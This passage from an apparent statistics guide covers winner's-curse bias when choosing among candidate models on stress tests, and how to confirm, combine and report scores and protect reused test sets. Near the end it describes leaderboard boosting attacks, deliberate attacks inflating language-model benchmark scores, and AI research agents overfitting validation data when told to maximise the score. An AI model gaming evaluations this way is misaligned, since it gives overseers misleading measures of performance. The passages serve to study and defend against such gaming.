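|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,500 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 82% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.52 | 1.4 | 75% | 46% |
| 1,500 | 500 | 1.62 | 2.0 | 52% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.67 | – | – | – |

The first division is best when the winner must meet a release threshold. All the error in the confirmed score affects whether the winner passes, including the luck of drawing easy or hard items, so precision matters more than an extra 0.2 points of quality. Precision matters less when the threshold is far below the expected score. If the threshold were 60%, the winner would almost certainly pass with any of the three divisions, and the team could use more items to choose the winner.

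An even split suits a comparison with the current model. Both models answer the same items, so their shared error cancels. The selection gain also matters more, because it is the lead the team is trying to detect. Moving from 500 to 1,000 selection items lowers the chance of success by only 3 percentage points and selects a better model.

Neither division makes the comparison reliable. A team would need about 2,700 confirmation items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 1.5 points. A team with only 2,000 items should expect an inconclusive result about half the time, even though its winner is usually better than the current model.

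If nobody will rely on the score, the team has no reason to hold items back and should use all 2,000 for selection.

### Carrying forward more than one finalist

In the running example, the winner of the first round leads the runner-up by only 0.65 points on average, so a team may prefer to keep several finalists and choose between them on the confirmation set. Suppose it takes the top three on 500 items, runs them on the other 1,500 and deploys the one that scores highest there. The selection gain rises from 1.32 to nearly 1.6 points, but the deployed model's confirmation score is now about 0.3 points too high on average. It would be 0.5 points too high if the three finalists were equally good. Both figures are much smaller than the 1.32 points of inflation in the first round, because there are fewer candidates and three times as many items.

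For many purposes, a bias of 0.3 points is acceptable in exchange for a better model. But if the team has to show that the model clears a threshold, it needs to correct for the second choice. Westphal and Brannath (2019), in *Improving Model Selection by Employing the Test Data*, tested this approach with common machine-learning methods on artificial data. Choosing the final model on the test data, with a correction for multiple tests, produced better models on average and made a successful evaluation more likely, without making the results too optimistic.

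Rink and Brannath developed a correction that gives a lower limit for the chosen model's true performance. It resamples the evaluation items, as in the maxT test, and uses the largest upward deviation among the finalists to decide how far below the measured score the limit should be. In one example, they trained 100 models to recognise breast cancer from measurements of cell nuclei and evaluated the finalists on 175 cases:

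| Finalists | Best score on the evaluation cases | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 96.0% | 92.8% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 92.0% |

Keeping six finalists did almost no harm because their scores were nearly identical, but it didn't help either. In Rink and Brannath's simulations, which had 50 to 150 evaluation cases, extra finalists did lead to slightly better models, though the advantage shrank as the data grew.

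*A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019) mentions one way to choose the number of finalists, which is to keep every model within one standard error of the best. In the running example, the standard error is 2 points, so this rule would keep six or seven of the 20 candidates. That is probably too many, because most of the standard error is shared by all the candidates and doesn't affect their ranking.

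Medical researchers face the same decision when they test several doses of a drug. *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean* (Bowden and Glimm, 2013) describes a trial of a lung drug that took two of four doses into its final stage. Keeping two lowered the risk of discarding a dose that worked, but it required a stricter test, and critics could call the estimate for the better dose biased. Bowden and Glimm suggest dropping the weakest options over several rounds until one remains for the final stage. A team can use its selection items to drop models in the same way, so that it tests only one on the confirmation set.

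### Combining both sets of items

A confirmed score leaves out the winner's results from selection. Averaging the winner's results over all the items would include them, but it would bring back part of the bias. Statisticians have found unbiased ways to combine the results from both stages of clinical trials that pick the best treatment in the first stage and test it again in the second.

Cohen and Sackrowitz (1989), in *Two stage conditionally unbiased estimators of the selected mean*, derived the first such estimate. In 2008, Bowden and Glimm extended it to stages of different sizes. For n items in the first stage and m in the second, their formula is:

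combined estimate = pooled score − σ√(n/(m(n + m))) × φ(W)/Φ(W)

W = (pooled score − runner-up's first-stage score) × √(n(n + m)/m)/σ

The pooled score is the winner's average over all n + m items, σ is the standard deviation of a single item's result, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The formula gives the expected value of the unbiased second-stage score, given the pooled score and that the winner beat the runner-up in the first stage.

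In the example of 20 identical models, each has a true score of 80% and is tested on its own 400 items. The winner scores 83.7% and the runner-up 82.8%. If the winner then scores exactly 80% on 400 new items, its pooled score is 81.9%, and the combined estimate, which corrects for selection, is 80.1%. If the runner-up had scored only 77.7%, the correction would be less than 0.01 points, because a winner that far ahead would have come first without much luck.

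*Conditionally unbiased estimation in the normal setting with unknown variances* (Robertson and Glimm, 2018) reports simulations with three equally good treatments and stages of equal size. The combined estimate had a mean squared error about 26% lower than that of the second stage alone, which is like having a third more data in the second stage. The pooled average was biased, but its mean squared error was lower still. A team might accept that bias if it wants the smallest error on average, but not if it has to defend its figure. The paper also corrects two mistakes in Cohen and Sackrowitz's published formula, so the later version is the one to use.

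The formula above assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which is wrong when they share items. *Correcting for selection bias in two-stage trials with multiple correlated outcomes* (Robertson, Prevost and Bowden, 2015) removed this assumption when the correlations are known. *Unbiased estimation in seamless phase II/III trials with unequal treatment effect variances* (Robertson, Prevost and Bowden, 2016) applied the method to the difference between a chosen treatment and a control, which corresponds to the difference between the winner and the current model. With two equally good treatments, the combined estimate's typical error was about a fifth smaller than that of an estimate from the second stage alone.

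Combining the stages helps most when the confirmation set is small. In the running example, a score on all 2,000 items has a standard error of about 1 point. The confirmed score alone has a standard error of 1.2 points with 1,500 confirmation items and 2.0 points with 500, so the selection items can add much more precision when there are only 500.

*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues, 2022), a review of these estimates, notes that they are unbiased only if the selection rule is also fixed in advance. If the team discussed the top three models and picked the one it liked best, the formula does not apply, but the confirmed score is still unbiased. Such adjustments are rare even in medicine. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* found 22 trials that tested several treatments in stages, and only two reported an adjusted estimate.

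### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Before running the winner on the confirmation set, the team should write down the threshold, the test and what it will do if the winner fails. "The model must reach 68%" is too vague, because a model with a true score of exactly 68% would reach that about half the time. If the team wants to be confident that the true score is above 68%, it can require at least 1,051 correct answers out of 1,500 (70.1%), which a model at exactly 68% would reach less than 5% of the time.

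The team should also decide in advance how it will calculate the score and its interval. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, quoted in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, says that methods for reducing bias in trial estimates "should be prospectively planned". Otherwise the team could calculate several estimates and report the one that passes.

If the winner fails, trying the runner-up on the same items raises the chance that a model passes by luck. Suppose all 20 candidates have a true score of exactly 68%. The winner passes about 5% of the time. The chance that the winner or the runner-up passes is about 8%, and if the team tries the whole list, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 21%. The 8% and 21% would be higher if the candidates did not share most of their error. In a test against an equally good current model, where the shared error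 cancels, the chance of a false success after 20 attempts is about 34%.

A team that wants a second attempt can split the 5% error rate in advance, for example into 4% for the winner and 1% for the runner-up. The winner would then need 70.1%, almost the same as before, and the runner-up 70.8%. The chance of wrongly passing either model is at most 5%, however similar they are. The team has to name both models before it sees any confirmation results.

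If the winner fails the held-out test, the safest fallback is to keep the current model and collect new items before testing another candidate. Failing does not prove that the winner's true score is below the 68% threshold. A score of 69.5% on 1,500 items would miss the pass mark, but the model's true score could easily be above 68%.

Even a properly confirmed score is biased if the team reports it only when the model passes. In the running example, with 1,500 confirmation items and a threshold of 68%, the scores of winners that pass are about 0.3 points too high on average. The team should therefore report failed confirmations too.

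### What new items of the same kind cannot show

A confirmation set measures how well the model does on more items like those in the stress set. If the team built its stress test from artificially blurred photographs, the winner may do well on 1,500 new blurred photographs and still fail on images from a dirty lens. Koh and colleagues cite research in which models that performed well on corrupted images did poorly when the dataset changed. They also cite a training method that made models more robust on a standard set of photographs but consistently less robust on satellite images. To find out whether the stress test resembles real use, the team needs data from real use, such as a small trial at a new hospital.

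Held-out items also fail to reveal scoring errors that affect both sets. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrated a related problem in research on decisions such as which city to send a refugee to. Researchers cannot observe how a refugee would have done in a different city, so they often estimate it with a predictive model. In a simulation where no assignment policy could raise employment, the usual evaluation still reported gains of about 60%. They also proved that using separate data to choose and evaluate a policy does not always prevent this, because the predictions can be biased in both halves.

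Most stress tests have known right answers, so they avoid this problem. But a team that uses a language model to grade its candidates' answers may have a similar one. If the grader scores long answers too high, a candidate that writes them will get inflated scores on both the selection items and the confirmation items. Checking a random sample of the grades by hand would help detect this.

### What to report

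Baygin and colleagues point out that naming the validation method is not enough for a reader to judge a result. Someone who wants to judge a choice among many candidates needs to know:

- **The candidates:** how many the team trained and tested, including failed runs, and how they differed. In the running example, this would be 20 copies that differed only in random seed.
- **The items:** where they came from, how many there were, which ones were related, and how the team divided them between selection and confirmation.
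- **The selection rule:** how the team chose the winner, including any tie-breaks, and whether it fixed the rule before seeing the scores.
- **The selection results:** the winner's score, the average and standard deviation of all the candidates' scores, and the discordance rate. With these, a reader can estimate how much of the lead was luck.
- **The confirmed score:** the result on the confirmation set with its interval, such as 71.3% (69.0% to 73.6%) on 1,500 items, kept separate from the selection score.
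- **The use of the confirmation set:** how many models the team ran on it, whether anyone had used it before, and whether any model failed.
- **The test:** the threshold or rival model, the pass mark, and the date on which the team fixed them.
- **Later changes:** anything the team did to the model after confirming it, such as retraining or compression.
- **The scope:** which real conditions the stress test is meant to represent, and what evidence the team has that it does.

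## Using the same items for more than one round of selection

A confirmation set gives an unbiased score only the first time it is used, but most teams use a stress set more than once. They score a batch of models, study the failures, change the training data and score the next batch on the same items. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes even tuning a model's settings on the test set as common practice. Reusing items does modest damage by itself, but the risk is larger when earlier scores influence which models the team builds next.

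### When later candidates depend on earlier scores

Suppose the team in the running example trains 20 new copies every month from an unchanged pipeline, scores them on the same 500 items and keeps the best copy so far. After a year the team has chosen the best of 240 candidates, and the formula for a single selection still applies. The winner's score is 2.0 points too high on average, compared with 1.3 after the first month.

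The formula fails once the team uses the scores to design new candidates. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an extreme case they call a boosting attack. Someone repeatedly submits random answers to the same set of yes-or-no questions and sees each score. They keep the submissions that scored above 50% and combine them by majority vote. The vote adds up each submission's small advantage over chance on these particular questions.

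With 500 questions and 100 random submissions, the best submission would score about 56% and the combined submission about 60%. With 500 submissions, the figures would be 57% and 71%. On new questions, all would score 50%. The combined submission adds only one entry to the log, so a correction based on the number of entries would leave most of the inflation in its score.

When k models are fixed in advance and scored on n items, the largest error in a score grows roughly like √(log k/n). Under the attack, it grows like √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 models therefore multiplies the largest error by about 1.4 if the models are fixed in advance, and by 10 under the attack.

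*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why counting only the models a team tried understates the size of its search. The usual corrections work if the list of models is known and does not depend on the test data. But if the team picks one of two next steps after each score, its tenth model is one of 512 it could have built, and a valid correction has to allow for all of them. Such choices include tuning settings, selecting input features and deciding when to stop training.

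Errors from lucky scores can also build up over several rounds. Suppose the team keeps a change to its model whenever the score rises, and one change truly lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, the standard error of a difference in the running example. The team will accept that change 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain will be too high by 2.2 points on average, according to a formula from Hu and Tang. The next round then starts from the changed model and its inflated score.

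### Releasing less of the score

One remedy is to limit what the team learns from each use of the items. Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, a hidden set of items that the team can query only through a program. Their program, Thresholdout, compares each model's score on the hidden set with its score on an open set that the team can use freely. For a stress test, the open set would be the selection items.

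If a model's open and hidden scores are close, the program returns the open score, so the team learns almost nothing about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold so that the team cannot work out the hidden score from the point where the program switches between the two scores. The program stops returning scores when the budget runs out. The number of models it can check grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, provided that few of them draw on the budget.

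The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for public competitions, does not need an open set. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a chosen margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. An attacker therefore cannot collect small lucky gains. A version that needs no tuning sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two models, which would be about 1.4 points in the running example.

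Blum and Hardt ran the boosting attack with 4,000 hidden labels against both a leaderboard that revealed every score and the Ladder. The first became badly biased. Under the Ladder, the bias was no larger than expected from picking the best of that many random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition through the Ladder and got almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm in such cases, but not that it would fix a leaderboard with serious overfitting.

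The proven guarantees need far more items than most stress sets contain. For k submissions scored on n items, the Ladder's worst-case error grows like the cube root of (log k)/n. Its published bound requires about 35,000 items to keep the reported best score within 10 points of the true value over 100 submissions. Thresholdout's theorem, with its stated constants, requires about 55 million items to keep 100 answers within 5 points with a budget of ten. Both methods may work with much less data, as the Ladder did under attack, but a team with 500 items cannot rely on the theorems.

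A stricter version of the same idea does work at that scale. Suppose a colleague holds the confirmation items and replies only "pass" or "fail", and the team stops at the first pass. Before each new attempt, the team knows only that every earlier model failed, so the items can't have influenced the next model in any other way. The team can therefore divide its 5% error rate among a fixed number of attempts, as it could for a winner and a runner-up named in advance, even if it designs each model after the previous one fails. With five attempts at 1% each, the pass mark for every attempt would be 70.8%, the same as the runner-up's. If the colleague also reveals the scores or the failed items, this argument no longer holds.

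The Ladder also suggests why reuse may be less harmful than feared. A researcher who responds only to clear improvements over the previous best in effect follows its rule. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can weaken when a test reports several scores, because a model can be the best in many ways. In the worst case, the number of items needed grows with log k for a fixed number of criteria, but with √k once the number of criteria is proportional to log k.

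Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by building thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two models at random, then combining the systems that had looked good. When the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record, the final system falsely came first in 49% of trials on average. The rate was 95% when the attacker saw the per-task scores of every system that no earlier system had matched or beaten on all tasks. These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. Still, experience with single-score leaderboards may not apply to a team that gets separate scores for blur, contrast and each camera.

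### Why public benchmarks held up

Heavy reuse of test items has inflated scores surprisingly little in public competitions. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Entrants saw their scores on one part of the test set throughout, while Kaggle kept the scores on the other part secret until the end. If entrants had adapted to the first part, their scores would have been higher on it than on the secret part.

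In most competitions, scores on the visible and secret items matched closely. The gaps were larger among the top 10% of submissions, but typically below 1 point of accuracy. In a speech recognition competition, where 24,263 submissions were scored on the same 3,171 visible items, the leading entries tended to do slightly better on the secret items. In an insurance competition, the leaders' visible scores were about 1 point too high.

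The exceptions resemble many stress tests. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large average gaps. One had a visible set of 90 items, and two had secret sets of 100 and 209. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. In the fifth, the visible and secret items came from different sources. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five as examples of adaptation to the test, because small or mismatched sets can produce large gaps without it. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, which is 20 times as many as in the running example.

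Kaggle entrants also saw only an overall score, but a team can usually inspect every stress item that its model got wrong. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gave AI research agents item-by-item access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score aggressively. The agents found strategies specific to that data and could not reproduce the gains without access to it.

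Another reason public benchmarks have a good record is that the models are alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. The discordance rate was therefore 15% instead of 38%, which lowers candidate-specific noise by more than a third.

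Mania and colleagues calculated how many models a team could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images while keeping every score within 1 percentage point of its true value with 95% probability. The standard calculation gives about 257,000, and accounting for the similarity between models gives roughly four times as many. For models from an automated search over network designs, which agreed on more than 97% of items, the number rose by a factor of 10 to 12. These counts assume that the team fixes the models in advance. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity also helps when the team chooses later models based on earlier results, but under stricter conditions.

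Similarity should also protect copies from one pipeline against the effects of reusing items, but it cannot replace a large test. On 500 items, even a single score has a standard error of 2 points, so similarity cannot keep every score within 1 point of the truth.

### Twenty rounds on the same questions

The most detailed evidence on small sets comes from Hu and Tang, who studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four questions it had answered incorrectly, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best new version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a selection set. Hu and Tang ran 20 rounds with the same selection set and measured the true effect on 600 held-out questions.

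They fixed the hypotheses and tests before the main study and ran each setting eight times. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The table gives averages in percentage points, with inflation measured for the final instruction:

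| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Scores were inflated by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the measured improvement from loops with 16 items was 12.5 points, while true accuracy fell slightly. Using more items led to clearly better instructions only on TREC, which had the most room for improvement.

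With 16 items, the inflation grew from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's own error. The single-selection model, adjusted for the fact that the loop accepts only apparent improvements, predicted the first-round errors well on average (9.0 points against an observed 9.1). For changes accepted later, which were compared with an instruction already chosen on the same items, it predicted that the measured gains would be 9.7 points too high, but they were only 5.2 points too high. Hu and Tang suggest that when an instruction scores well by luck, later ones have trouble beating its score, an effect they call lock-in. This would slow the growth of inflation, but it could also make the loop reject real improvements.

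These loops chose among rewritten instructions, so the size of their inflation is not a good guide for a team choosing among random seeds. A rewrite can do far more damage than a change of seed. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace. A selection set of 16 items is also very small. The loops are more like repeatedly changing the training data or code in response to stress-test failures and keeping whatever scores higher.

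### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tried three rules that required stronger evidence before accepting a change, and none reliably improved the final instruction. With 16 items, a significance test at the 5% level accepted only two changes in eight runs of the smaller model on TREC. It cut inflation from 17.3 to 5.9 points, but also cut the real gain from 13.7 to 6.3.

The second rule chose the best rewrite on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third estimated each rewrite's true effect using results from a pilot study. In whole runs on reused items, the second and third rules finished 1.6 and 2.1 points below simple keep-if-better, averaged over the four settings with 16 items, although chance could explain either difference. The third rule had done better in an earlier test of single decisions on fresh items, where it gained 0.8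 points per decision over keep-if-better, mainly by accepting fewer changes.

Measuring the total gain on unused items worked better. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the one reached after 19 rounds on 64 questions not used in selection. For loops with 16 selection items, this removed the average bias of 10.8 points in the reported gain and cut the root-mean-square error of that gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget for testing candidates.

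An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average real gain in these runs, 6.2 points. With 128 audit questions, the error was 4.4 points. Shrinking each accepted gain needed no new questions and also removed most of the average bias. However, it left an error of 10.7 points because it cannot detect lucky gains that build up when the loop reuses the same questions.

### Tools that search for better prompts

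Hu and Tang found the same problem in the validation scores of two published prompt optimizers. GEPA studies a model's failures, writes new instructions and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 generates a pool of instructions first and then searches among them. Both used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and the table gives average gains over the starting instruction in five runs:

| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
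|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The GEPA figures are for a budget of 1,000 evaluations. With a budget of 2,250, the reported gain on TREC using 16 items was 26.5 points too high. When GEPA started from an instruction it had already optimized, the reported gains using 16 items were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. These results do not cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, which its developers measured on separate test sets.

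GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of the validation set. With 2,250 evaluations, it could build a pool of 91 candidates using 16 items but only 9 using 256, and the larger pool seems to have made up for the noisier selection. MIPROv2 had nearly the same pool of instructions with either set size, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. A team choosing among a fixed set of trained models also has a pool that does not shrink as items are added, so extra items should help it choose a better model and report its performance more accurately.

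A large validation gain can accompany a loss on held-out questions. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, an optimizer called SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits on a question-answering task. The selection score rose by 15.6 points, but the held-out score fell by 3.2. On a mathematics test in the same study, GEPA's validation gain did carry over to held-out questions, so the team needed the held-out scores to know which gain to trust.

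### Keeping a stress set useful

The team should log every look at the stress set, including abandoned runs, early-stopping decisions and occasions when someone reads the failed items. The easiest way is to have the evaluation script record the date, the model, what it showed and who saw it. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (2020) proposes that public repositories keep similar records of the tests researchers run on shared data. It notes that an exact count would require restricting access. A team that controls its own stress set can restrict access more easily.

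It should also reserve some items from the start. With 1,500 spare items, for example, it could make three audit sets of 500 and use each once, after a major phase of development, to score both the first model and the current one. If the two models disagree on 20% of items, the measured gain will have a standard error of 2 percentage points.

Audits of this size can detect only severe wear from reuse. The difference between the gain on the old stress set and the gain on an audit set would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so only a gap of more than 5.5 points would be clear. It is safer to decide in advance when to retire a set, for example after a fixed number of rounds or as soon as someone has used its failures to write training data.

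The team should select replacement items from the same sources and in the same way as the originals, then score the current model and a few earlier ones on both sets. If the earlier models' scores drop by as much as the current model's, the new items are probably harder.

Replacing the items every round is not necessarily better. Hu and Tang ran a small exploratory test on TREC, with 64 items and three runs of each kind. The runs with fresh items accepted twice as many changes but gained 14.4 points, while those that reused their items gained 21.3. When most changes are harmful, each fresh comparison gives a harmful change another chance to win by luck. A team that changes its items often should therefore require a clear lead before replacing its current model.

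If a team reuses a set of items, its report on the chosen model should also state how many rounds of selection used that set, whether people saw overall scores or individual failures, and whether those results influenced training. If the team has no unused items left, it should say so and call the score a development result.
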